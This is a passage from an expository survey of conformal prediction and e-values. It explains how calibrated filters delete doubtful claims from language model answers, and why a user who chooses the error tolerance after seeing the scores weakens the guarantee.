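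Other conversions lose less in the range of p-values that matters. Ramdas and Wang list $1/\sqrt{p} - 1$, which gives a larger e-value than $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for every p-value below 0.25 and a smaller one above. Vovk and Wang also average the family over all values of $\kappa$, which gives larger e-values for extremely small p-values. The table shows the smallest level that each conversion supports.

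| p-value | $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$ | $E = 1/\sqrt{p} - 1$ | Average over $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |

The user has to pick the conversion before seeing the p-value. Some statisticians instead look at the p-value and then choose the $\kappa$ that gives the largest result, which converts a p-value of 0.01 to about 8. Vovk and Wang call this result an overoptimistic upper bound and not a valid e-value. The epidemiologist made the same mistake by choosing the level, rather than $\kappa$, after seeing the data.

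No conversion can give more than $1/p$. Because $f$ is decreasing, it is at least $f(p)$ between 0 and $p$, so its integral is at least $p \cdot f(p)$, and that integral cannot exceed 1. To get the full 100 from a p-value of 0.01, $f$ must equal 100 up to 0.01 and 0 beyond, and a user who picks that function has fixed the level at 0.01 in advance. In the opposite direction, Vovk and Wang prove that $1/E$, capped at 1, is the best p-value one can get from an e-value without knowing its distribution, so there is no function to choose. Converting back and forth therefore does not recover the loss. Grünwald recommends designing e-values directly where possible, because converted ones are usually weaker than they need to be. For exchangeable scores, the ratio from 1998 is an e-value designed directly.

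## 2023 to 2026: conformal prediction applied to language model answers

The researchers who applied conformal prediction to language models used ranks rather than the ratio from 1998, so their guarantees hold only for a tolerance fixed in advance. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the first attempts, which stayed close to the original prediction sets. For a multiple-choice question, the set lists the options that the test did not reject. For an open question, it contains several possible responses, and the user still has to work out which to believe. Mohri and Hashimoto wanted to give the user a single text, so their method deletes the doubtful claims from the model's answer.

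### Deleting claims until the rest is probably true

Mohri and Hashimoto treat each text as shorthand for the set of all statements that imply it. For example, "Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" implies "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but the second statement does not imply the first. A text is correct exactly when its set contains the true answer. Deleting claims makes the set larger, because more statements imply a text that claims less. This let Mohri and Hashimoto use the theory of prediction sets without writing out a set.

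The filter has five steps:

1. A language model answers the prompt, and a second call to a model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring rule gives every claim a number, high if the claim looks true.
3. For each of the $n$ calibration prompts, where people have already labelled the claims, the method finds the highest score of any false claim. Call this score $s_i$. If an answer has no false claim, $s_i$ is lower than any possible score.
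4. The method sorts these $n$ scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new prompt, the method deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold, and a model merges the remaining claims into prose.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims for nine calibration prompts, one per prompt, score 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 4.2. For a tolerance of 0.2, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 3.4. If the claims in a new answer score 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9, the filter keeps the first two.

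The filter errs only if the highest-scoring false claim in the new answer scores above the threshold. By the same counting argument as for the rank p-value, this happens with probability $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$ if there are no ties, which is at most $\alpha$. In the example it is 2/10. If every answer contains a false claim, the probability is also within $1/(n+1)$ of $\alpha$, so the filter uses almost all of its tolerance and leaves little room for a user who later wants to claim a stronger guarantee.

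Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to answer the prompts, split the answers into claims and merge the claims that remained. Their most useful scoring rule has the model generate five more answers to the same prompt and counts how many support the claim, using the model's own confidence rating to break ties. The guarantee holds for scores of any quality, even random ones, but with random scores the filter has to delete far more true claims.

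They used 50 biography requests from FActScore, a test of factual accuracy; 50 real search queries from Natural Questions; and 50 math problems from MATH. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies had no false claims before filtering. The filter raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. About three quarters of the answers to the search queries and math problems were already free of errors, and the filter raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points. It removed about a quarter of the claims from the search query answers and a tenth from the math answers. These results are for a model from the winter of 2023–24, and a model that makes fewer false claims would need less deletion.

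In one math problem, GPT-4 had to add $i^5$, $i^{-25}$ and $i^{45}$. It gave all three terms the value $i$ and got $3i$. At a tolerance of 0.1, the filter deleted the false value of the middle term and the false total, so the merged text stopped at $i + i^{-25} + i$ and left the last step to the reader. An answer with no claims also counts as correct, as with one high jumper's biography, where the filter deleted every claim and the output only recommended a search engine.

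The share of error-free answers stayed close to the target when averaged over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves. It varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which is expected with only 25 calibration prompts. With 25 prompts, the filter keeps nothing at tolerances below 1/26, or about 0.04.

### Thresholds by topic and tolerances by prompt

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) criticized this filter for being less reliable on some topics than others and for deleting too much. In their experiment with biographies, the filter's error rate varied with the number of people who looked up the subject on Wikipedia.

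Their remedy replaces the single threshold with a function $g(X)$ of features $X$ of the prompt and the response, such as the topic. They choose $g$ to minimise the sum of the losses $\ell(s_i - g(X_i))$, where

$$\ell(r) = (1-\alpha)\,r \ \text{ if } r \ge 0, \qquad \ell(r) = \alpha\,|r| \ \text{ if } r < 0 .$$

To see what this loss does, imagine raising the threshold slightly for every prompt in one group. Each prompt whose best-scoring false claim lies above the threshold lowers the total in proportion to $1-\alpha$, and each of the others raises it in proportion to $\alpha$. At the minimum these effects cancel, so

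$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\#\{\text{above}\} = \alpha\cdot\#\{\text{below}\}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{\#\{\text{above}\}}{\#\{\text{group}\}} = \alpha .$$

The prompts above the cutoff are those where the filter would let a false claim through, so the error rate within the group is $\alpha$. The same is true of every group the researcher lists beforehand, even if the groups overlap. Cherian and colleagues include the new prompt in the fit, with a trial value for its unknown score, and add a little randomness to the cutoff. These two steps guarantee an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ for new prompts in each group.

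The tolerance can likewise vary from prompt to prompt. With a tolerance of $\alpha(X_i)$ for each prompt, the balance condition makes the number of errors in a group equal to the sum of the tolerances in that group. Cherian and colleagues learn the function $\alpha(X)$ on separate data, seeking the smallest tolerance at which the filter still keeps at least 70% of the claims. In one example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. The original filter, set to a 90% chance of a fully factual text, deleted nearly everything. The new method kept almost the whole answer and estimated a 63% chance that the text it kept was fully factual.

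They tested this on several thousand medical questions. The stated chances ranged from 50% to 85% and agreed well with the actual shares of error-free answers. They also trained a better scoring rule, a weighted combination of four existing ones. At a fixed tolerance of 0.1, it kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for the rule that counts supporting answers.

Ranks can therefore be used with a tolerance that varies from prompt to prompt, provided that the rule for choosing it is known before calibration. The guarantee holds separately within each narrow band of stated tolerances, such as 0.15 to 0.20. In that band, the error rate is at most 0.20 and every stated tolerance is at least 0.15, so the expected size distortion (the average ratio of actual error to stated tolerance) is at most 4/3. The limit is closer to 1 for higher bands. The guarantee does not cover a user who looks at an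 answer's scores and then states a different tolerance.

### Keeping a step only with its premises

Deleting individual claims works better for a biography than for a proof. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution from which the filter deleted a true step giving a second formula for the slope of a line. The filter kept the next step, which set "these" two formulas equal. Every remaining claim was true, but the reader could no longer follow the argument.

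Rubin-Toles and colleagues call a text coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. They ask a language model to draw a graph of which claims depend on which. For every possible threshold, the method removes the claims that look too risky, then any claim that has lost one of its premises. For each calibration answer, it finds the point at which the remaining claims first stop being coherently factual, and then it applies the same quantile calculation as before. A bad graph may cause needless deletions, but it cannot break the guarantee, because calibration measures how the whole procedure performs, including the graph.

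On the MATH problems from the 2024 study, this method reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. The researchers also tried pruning the steps without premises after applying the original filter. The result was coherent but stricter than the user had asked for, because the pruning removed more errors than the calibration had accounted for.

They then gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original solutions had an error rate of 28%. With a tolerance of 0.05, this fell to 10% when the model started from a coherent partial solution, but only to 26% when it started from claims the filter had judged one at a time.

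A simpler rule assumes that each step depends on all the steps before it. The candidates of Dhillon and colleagues (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) follow this rule. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested it and found that, at most tolerances, it kept fewer claims on MATH than their graphs did. It did better on a second collection of reasoning problems, whose solutions seem more linear.

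### The threshold is a p-score

None of these filters mentions p-values, but Dhillon and colleagues show that they compute them implicitly. Let $v$ be the score of a claim or candidate answer in the new response, and let $\tau$ be the threshold, the $k$-th smallest of $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
v > \tau \;&\Longleftrightarrow\; \#\{i \le n : s_i < v\} \ge (1-\alpha)(n+1) \\
&\Longleftrightarrow\; \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge v\} \le n - (1-\alpha)(n+1) = \alpha(n+1) - 1 \\
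&\Longleftrightarrow\; \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge v\}}{n+1} \le \alpha .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because $v$ exceeds the $k$-th smallest score exactly when at least $k$ scores are below $v$. The number of scores below $v$ is a whole number, so rounding $k$ up makes no difference. The second line instead counts the scores that are at least $v$, and the third adds 1 and divides by $n+1$.

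The fraction in the last line is the rank p-value from 1999, which Dhillon and colleagues call the p-score of the answer. In the example with nine calibration prompts, the claims with scores of 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9 have p-scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Keeping the claims with p-scores of at most 0.2 leaves the same two as the threshold of 3.4.

The p-scores contain more information than the filtered text because they show what the filter would have kept at every tolerance. Someone can easily be tempted to choose the tolerance after seeing them. The same is true of a user who draws curves from her own calibration data to show how much text survives at each tolerance.

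### Reporting a smaller tolerance afterwards

Dhillon and colleagues describe how this might happen with the problem about Seth's age. The user sets a tolerance of 0.1, and the filter keeps the first two steps of the solution. She then notices that a tolerance of 0.01 would have kept the same two steps, so she reports 0.01 because it conveys much more assurance. The chance that the text is wrong has not changed, because the text is the same.

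In the simplest case, there is one answer per prompt and there are 99 calibration prompts. Suppose the user reports a tolerance of 0.01 if the p-score is 0.01, and otherwise keeps her original tolerance of 0.1. A wrong answer gets a p-score of 0.01 on 1% of all prompts. If she reports 0.01 on a fifth of her prompts, the error rate among those is 5%, five times what she stated. Her overall error rate is still at most the 10% she originally promised.

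If every answer is wrong, Hemerik and Koning's formula for two levels gives an expected size distortion of 1.9.

With more calibration prompts, the user could choose a tolerance below 0.01. In the extreme case, the user reports the p-score itself as the tolerance. When a prompt has several candidate answers, the worst possible choice of tolerance is $P$, the lowest p-score among the wrong answers, because this is the smallest tolerance at which the filter makes an error. As with ordinary tests, the expected size distortion is at most $\mathbb{E}[1/P]$, however the user chooses the tolerance.

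Suppose that every prompt has at least one wrong answer and that there are no ties. Under exchangeability, the best-scoring wrong answer to the new prompt is equally likely to rank first, second, or in any other place up to $n+1$ among all the best-scoring wrong answers. If it ranks in place $r$, then $P = r/(n+1)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1P\right] = \sum_{r=1}^{n+1} \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+1}{r} = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{n+1} .$$

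This sum is called a harmonic number. It is about 5.2 for 99 calibration prompts and 7.5 for 999. Every tenfold increase in the calibration data adds about 2.3, and the sum has no upper limit. More calibration data improves a filter with a fixed tolerance, because the filter's error rate varies less from one calibration set to the next. For someone who reports the p-score, more data allows smaller tolerances, and each newly available rank adds a term to the sum.

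A ceiling on the tolerance only partly solves the problem. Suppose the user rejects any answer with a p-score above $C$ and otherwise reports the p-score. The sum then stops at $C(n+1)$, rounded down to a whole number. With a ceiling of 0.05 and 999 calibration prompts, the sum has 50 terms and is about 4.5. The table shows the worst-case expected size distortion for several amounts of data.

| Calibration prompts | Smallest p-score | No ceiling | Ceiling 0.1 | Ceiling 0.05 |
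|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

The result depends only weakly on the assumption that every prompt has a wrong answer. Suppose that only $m$ of the $n+1$ prompts, including the new one, have a wrong answer. The new prompt is one of them with probability $m/(n+1)$, and its best-scoring wrong answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to $m$. Each rank $r$ still has probability $1/(n+1)$ and still contributes $(n+1)/r$, so the only change is that the sum stops at $m$. If half of 1,000 prompts have no wrong answer, the worst case falls from 7.5 to 6.8. If 90% have none, it falls to 5.2. The worst-case averages that Dhillon and colleagues measured for p-scores, between 7 and 10, are about the size this calculation predicts.

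With several answers per prompt, a real user will usually do better than the worst case, because she doesn't know which answers are wrong and so can't choose the worst tolerance. But when each response is a single answer, she reaches the worst case by accepting every answer with the tolerance set to its p-score.

### Reliable on average, unreliable for artworks

Replacing p-scores with e-values would protect a user who chooses her tolerance late, but these filters would still have several other weaknesses. One is that the guarantee is an average over prompts, so it can fail for particular kinds of prompt. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They generated 300 long answers in each of eight categories, including movies, landmarks and artworks, and calibrated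 a single threshold so that 80% of the filtered answers would be free of errors. With answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B, 88% of the filtered answers about movies were free of errors, but only 65% of those about artworks were.

The method of Cherian and colleagues can enforce the target in each category, but only if the categories are supplied. Rubashevskii and colleagues avoid this requirement by rescaling the scores. A small neural network, trained on separate data, uses a prompt's content to estimate the threshold for similar prompts. The method divides each score by the estimate for its prompt, then calibrates a single threshold as before. This reduced the average gap between a category's error-free share and the 80% target from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. Calibrating each category separately reduced the gap to 0.5. The method of Cherian and colleagues reduced it to 2.1 and was too cautious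 in every category.

Despite the improvement, the shares varied more between random splits of the data, with standard deviations of roughly 5 to 6.5 points instead of 3 to 4.6. The improvement was also observed only in experiments and is not guaranteed. The theorem of Rubashevskii and colleagues holds however poor the network's estimates are, but it covers only the overall average, whereas the theorem of Cherian and colleagues covers every group on the list.

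### How much text survives

The rescaled filter was fairer across categories than the original, but it did not keep more text overall. To reach the 80% target, both filters deleted about 81% of the true claims in Gemma's answers and about 82% of those in answers from Mistral 7B, another small model. On average, four or five claims per answer remained.

The main cause of over-filtering is a weak scoring rule. If false claims often score higher than true ones, the threshold has to be high, and most true claims fall below it. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six rules by how well they separated false claims from true ones. For Gemma's answers, the best rule got only 0.24 on a measure where random scores got 0.14. E-values cannot fix a weak scoring rule. At the same fixed tolerance, they keep no more claims than ranks do, and usually fewer, so over-filtering is a more serious problem for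 them.

One response is to weaken the guarantee. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allow up to three false claims per text, because their scores were too weak to keep much of the text under a stricter guarantee. They argue that this is acceptable for low-stakes requests such as holiday tips. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, in which only a certain share of the claims has to be true, but found that it saved little text from removal.

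*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) changes which answer the user gets instead of cutting claims out of it. The method draws 20 responses to each prompt, scores each response by the product of its claim scores, and discards those below a calibrated threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining responses and the option to abstain. In the paper's experiments, abstention had a weight of 0.1 and the 20 responses shared the other 0.9. The method then abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses remain, 69% of the time if only one remains, and always if none do.

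The new method was compared with the 2024 filter on 682 biographies and 500 math problems, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both methods met their targets. On the math problems, the older filter often left solutions incomplete at targets of 60% or more, while the new method lost much less. It tended to give whole solutions to the easier problems and none to the hard ones. On the biographies, when the new method answered, its answers were fuller but slightly less likely to be entirely true. With abstentions included, a language model acting as judge preferred the older filter's heavily cut texts. The exact guarantee applies to a choice among the 20 sampled responses. For other ways of sampling from the model, it holds only in the limit of many samples.

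### How often a model must stay silent

Any of these methods can meet its target by abstaining more often, so a guarantee can look better than it is. Suppose a filter with a tolerance of 0.1 returns an empty text for 80% of prompts. It can make errors on 10% of all prompts and still meet its target, but half of the answers the user sees would then contain errors.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a stricter criterion, under which the average error among the answers given must be at most $\alpha$. This puts a lower limit on abstention. Let $\mu$ be the model's average error when it answers everything, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the share of prompts that it answers. The answers it gives contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$, and those it withholds contribute at most $1-p$. Therefore

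$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha} .$$

A model with an average error of 42% and a target of 10% has to withhold at least 36% of its answers, regardless of the quality of the scores or the amount of calibration data. On one set of search questions, where the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time, the minimum was 78%. Under the older criterion, which counts errors over all prompts, the same argument gives a minimum of $\mu - \alpha$, the average error minus the target, if the method can only show or withhold whole answers.

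Kotte then tried to certify 716 combinations of model, data set, scoring rule and target, with targets of at most 0.20. To certify a combination, a test had to find a score threshold above which the average error met the target, with at most a 10% chance of a false certificate. The most successful test used e-values. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each calibration example in turn that the average error is below the target. If the average error is at or above the target, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, so the final wealth is an e-value. The test issues a certificate once the wealth reaches 10. It certified 80 combinations, while tests based on two standard inequalities certified 72 and 51. Kotte fixed all the targets beforehand, so the comparison did not test tolerances chosen afterwards. Most of the other combinations failed under every test, largely because the models made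 too many errors.

### Whose labels, and which prompts

All these error rates are relative to the calibration labels. Mohri and Hashimoto checked their claims by hand with a search engine. Later studies needed thousands of labels and used language models to produce them. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare its own medical claims with reference answers, many of which also came from a language model. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked 40 of their automatic labels against human judgement and found good agreement. Most of the mistakes were true claims marked as false, which make a filter more cautious. If a labelling model accepts false claims, the threshold will be too low, and neither p-scores nor e-values will show it.

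The prompts matter as much as the labels, because calibration helps only if new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A mismatch raises the error rate by a larger proportion when the tolerance is small. Suppose that 1% of new prompts come from an unfamiliar field in which the model's wrong answers score higher than anything in the calibration data. A filter with a tolerance of 0.1 then has an error rate of about 11%, which most users could accept. With a tolerance of 0.01, the error rate is about 2%, twice the tolerance.

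If a user reports p-scores, each of those unfamiliar prompts gets the smallest possible value. With 999 calibration prompts, that value is 1/1,000, so each unfamiliar prompt counts as 1,000 in the expected size distortion, and together they add about 10. The ratio e-value can be distorted just as much if the raw scores have no upper limit. But if the scores cannot exceed 1 and average 0.5 in the calibration data, the ratio stays below 2 and the unfamiliar prompts add only about 0.01. How well an e-value withstands such a shift therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on their ranks.

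A guarantee that covers each topic separately still holds when users ask more about one topic and less about another, provided the model is as reliable on each topic as before. Cherian and colleagues extend this to any family of shifts that the researcher specifies beforehand. Rubashevskii and colleagues mention another approach from 2026, which gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. Neither approach helps with prompts unlike anything in the calibration data.

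Kotte tested harder cases by calibrating the threshold on one data set and using it on another, such as a different collection of trivia questions. The error rate among the answers given exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. Continually adjusting the threshold in response to errors did no better at any of seven speeds. The trials were severe. The models' average error rate on the new data was at least 40%, so even a perfectly calibrated method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers.

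One monitor, which stops answering whenever it cannot certify the error rate, kept errors within the target in all 16 trials. On easier data it still answered between 65% and 97% of the prompts. But it needs the correct answer to every prompt, including those it declined to answer. Kotte proves that some information about declined prompts is necessary. If the prompts can change in any way, a method that receives feedback only on the answers it gives can guarantee the target only by never answering.

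## 2023 to 2025: prediction sets whose tolerance may depend on the data

The filters for language model answers require users to fix the tolerance, or the rule for choosing it, before calibration. From 2023, statisticians looked for conformal methods without this restriction. They mostly worked in the original conformal setting, where the method outputs a set of labels for a new object and makes an error if the set omits the true label. Here, a raw score is high when a label fits the object badly, and the set excludes labels with unusually high scores.

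### What the user has seen

The remedy depends on what the user looks at before she chooses a tolerance. She might look only at the calibration data. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst with two classes who starts with a tolerance of 0.05, finds that most prediction sets contain both classes, and considers 0.2 instead. If she settles on one tolerance for all later objects, the harm is limited because, with enough calibration data, she knows the error rate at every tolerance almost exactly. Bounds that hold for all tolerances at once cover this choice, and so do e-values.

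A user might also choose the tolerance after looking at the new prompt. Suppose that half of all prompts are hard. At a tolerance of 0.05, a filter errs on 10% of the hard prompts and none of the easy ones. At 0.2, it errs on 30% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones. The overall error rate equals the tolerance in both cases. But if she states 0.05 for hard prompts and 0.2 for easy ones, the size distortion (actual error divided by stated tolerance) is 2 on the hard prompts and 0.5 on the easy ones, or 1.25 on average. More calibration data would not help. The method of Cherian and colleagues handles this choice if she fixes her rule for setting the tolerance before calibration, while e-values handle it without that condition.

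Finally, she might look at the new item's own scores, like the user who reported an answer's p-score as her tolerance. Then more calibration data makes the worst case worse. For a single item, only e-values protect a user who may choose her tolerance in any way, because Koning proved that the only p-values that keep the expected size distortion at or below 1 are reciprocals of e-values.

### Bounds that hold for every tolerance at once

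Sarkar and Kuchibhotla do without e-values. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the true label of a new object scores at most $t$. A set that keeps every label with a score up to $t$ contains the true label with exactly this probability. The share of calibration scores that are at most $t$, written $\hat F(t)$, estimates it. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of this estimate at all thresholds together. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data,

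$$F(t) \;\ge\; \hat F(t) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for every } t .$$

For 1,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the square-root margin is 0.043. For each tolerance $\alpha$, the method takes the lowest threshold at which $\hat F(t)$ minus the margin is at least $1-\alpha$. The analyst can then compare the sets at all tolerances on the calibration data and pick the tolerance she prefers.

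At a tolerance of 0.2, the threshold has to cover 84.3% of the calibration scores instead of 80%. This margin is moderate and has the same effect as lowering the tolerance to 0.157. At a tolerance of 0.01, the threshold would have to cover 103.3% of the scores, which is impossible, so the prediction set contains every label. A tolerance of 0.01 becomes usable only with more than 18,400 calibration examples, and reducing the margin to half the tolerance takes about 74,000.

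The margin is wider than necessary at small tolerances because it has the same width everywhere, although the estimate is more precise near the ends of the curve. With 1,000 examples, the typical sampling error is about 0.016 where the error rate is 50%, but only 0.003 where it is 1%. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's algorithm accepts any confidence band for $F$, so a band that narrows towards the ends would reduce this excess. However, 1,000 examples contain only about ten scores beyond the 1% point, too few for any band to be narrow relative to a 1% error rate.

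This guarantee is stronger than the usual marginal one in one respect, because it holds for the analyst's actual calibration set in all but 5% of cases. But it requires independent draws from a single distribution, and exchangeability is not enough. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also mention a simpler option, which is to choose the tolerance on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest.

None of this protects a user who sets the tolerance based on the new item's score. With unlimited calibration data, the margin is zero and the user knows every error rate exactly. The p-value of the true label is then uniform, and Koning's researcher, who states 1% when she can and 5% otherwise, still has an expected size distortion of 1.8. With less data, the margin happens to give some protection, because no label can be excluded at a tolerance below it. With 1,000 examples, the worst-case expected distortion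 is about $\ln(1 + 1/0.043)$, or 3.2, compared with 7.5 for plain ranks. With 100,000 examples, it rises to about 5.5.

A related bound does let the user look at the new scores, but only for a whole batch of items. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) compares $m$ new items with the same $n$ calibration examples and shows that the resulting p-values behave like draws from an urn. The urn starts with one ball of each of $n+1$ colours, one for each possible rank. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so ranks that have already come up become more likely. This happens because all the new items share one calibration set, so an unrepresentative set affects all their p-values.

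From this they derive a margin $\lambda$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors in the batch is at most $\alpha + \lambda$ for every $\alpha$ at once. The user may therefore study all the new scores before choosing, provided that she applies the same tolerance to the entire batch. This result needs only exchangeability (and no ties). The margin depends mainly on the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$, which is always smaller than the batch. For 1,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence, Gazin and colleagues' formula gives these margins:

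| New items in the batch | Effective sample size | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 91 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The bound is uninformative for a single item, because the share of errors is then either 0 or 1 and a margin of 1 allows both. It therefore doesn't help someone who asks a language model one question and looks at the answer's score.

### Sets built from e-values

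*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) builds prediction sets that allow a different tolerance for every item. The method computes the ratio e-value $E_y$ for each candidate label $y$ as if $y$ were the true label. It keeps the labels with $E_y < 1/\tilde\alpha$, where $\tilde\alpha$ is the tolerance the user chose after seeing the data. The set misses the true label only if that label's e-value is at least $1/\tilde\alpha$, so Koning's result for tests applies, and the expected size distortion is at most 1.

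The theorem holds even if the tolerance depends on the true label. Chugg and colleagues include this worst case in their definition of post-hoc validity, which takes the tolerance at which an error counts most for each data set and then averages over data sets. A user does not know the true label, but she can compute the score of every candidate label from the new object, and the guarantee still holds if she uses all these scores to choose the tolerance.

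The ratio's other name, the soft-rank e-value, makes sense if we write its reciprocal next to the rank p-value:

$$\frac1E = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\frac{s_i}{s_{n+1}} , \qquad\qquad P = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\mathbf 1\!\left\{\frac{s_i}{s_{n+1}}\ge 1\right\} .$$

Each calibration score adds 1 to the rank if it is at least as large as the new score and 0 otherwise. In the soft rank, each calibration score adds an amount proportional to its size, so a score half as large as the new one adds one half.

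This softness can make the sets very large. Gauthier and colleagues show that the set keeps every label with a score below

$$\frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{(n+1)\tilde\alpha - 1} ,$$

which, with plenty of calibration data, is the average score divided by the tolerance. Suppose the task is to predict a number, the raw score is the absolute error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The average score is 0.80. At a tolerance of 0.05, the interval extends 16 units on either side of the prediction, while the rank-based interval extends 1.96.

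Much of this excess comes from a poor choice of scale. Any power of the absolute error is an equally valid score. Squared errors give an interval of 4.5 units on either side, fourth powers 2.8, and sixth powers 2.6. The last is about a third wider than the rank-based interval. High powers exaggerate the largest errors, which brings the e-values closer to the all-or-nothing pattern for which Markov's inequality is exact. The best power depends on the tolerance (at 0.2 the fourth power does better than the sixth), but the user has to choose the power before knowing the tolerance. In another experiment in their first 2025 paper, Gauthier and colleagues used the reciprocal of the fourth root of the model's probability as the score because it worked well on their data, and they left a theoretical explanation open.

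### Choosing the size of the set first

A doctor may have time to consider only three possible diagnoses. Ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee a set that small, because the tolerance is fixed and the data determine the size. In *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025), the user instead sets a maximum size $T$. The method computes the e-value of every label and finds the smallest tolerance that leaves at most $T$ labels in the set. This tolerance is the reciprocal of the $(T+1)$-th smallest e-value, or 1 if that reciprocal is greater than 1.

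Take a classifier that distinguishes four animals. The score of a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and the scores of 99 calibration photos add up to 20. For a new photo, the results might be:

| Label | Model's probability | Score | E-value | Excluded from tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.52 | never |
| Dog | 0.08 | 2.53 | 11.2 | 0.089 |
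| Fox | 0.015 | 4.20 | 17.4 | 0.058 |
| Rabbit | 0.005 | 5.30 | 20.9 | 0.048 |

A user who wants a single label gets "cat" with a tolerance of 0.089. If she allows two labels, she gets "cat or dog" with a tolerance of 0.058. She may compare these options before deciding, and she may let the number of labels allowed depend on the photo. In one experiment, Gauthier and colleagues allowed one to three labels, depending on how varied the labels of the 20 most similar calibration images were.

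To argue for fixing the size of the prediction set, they first use data on 569 breast tumours, which a classifier sorted into benign and malignant with 97.7% accuracy. They repeated the experiment 200 times, each time calibrating on half of the test cases and predicting the label of one of the others. The rank method with a tolerance of 0.02 gave 166 sets with one label, 33 with both labels and one empty set, whereas the backward method never gives more than one label.

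That comparison favours the backward method. With only about 85 tumours, half of the test cases, a tolerance of 0.02 is close to the smallest the rank method can achieve, because a label is excluded only if it scores higher than every calibration case. When Gauthier and colleagues gave the rank method the average tolerance that the backward method had reported, it produced 196 sets with one label and only 4 with both. The backward method gives a single label even in those few cases, but the diagnosis is no more certain, and a doctor has to notice the uncertainty in the reported tolerance instead of the set.

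### From size distortion to coverage

Most users would rather know how often the sets contain the true label than an average of ratios. Gauthier and colleagues get from one to the other with a first-order Taylor approximation, in which the average of a ratio becomes a ratio of averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{miss}\mid\tilde\alpha)}{\tilde\alpha}\right] \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{P}(\text{miss})}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde\alpha]} .$$

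Since the left side is at most 1, the probability of a miss is at most about the average stated tolerance. This is the expected-level bound, which Koning rejects as a replacement for size distortion. Gauthier and colleagues state that the approximation is good if $\tilde\alpha$ stays close to its mean.

The approximation can fail if the tolerance varies a lot. Suppose a user states a tolerance of 0.01 for the easy half of her objects, where the sets never miss, and 0.2 for the hard half, where they miss 40% of the time. The size distortion is 0 on the easy half and 2 on the hard half, so its average is 1 and the e-value guarantee holds. But the sets miss 20% of the time overall, while the average stated tolerance is 10.5%. One would expect errors to concentrate where the stated tolerance is high if the user relaxes it for hard objects.

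Gauthier and colleagues first tested the approximation on images of handwritten characters in 62 classes, using 2,000 calibration images and sets of at most three or five labels. They then tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, using 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration images and sets of at most one, two or three labels, and ran each setting 200 times. In all these experiments, the sets missed the true label less often than the average stated tolerance allowed. The slack in Markov's inequality probably helped, since it leaves room for a fairly poor approximation.

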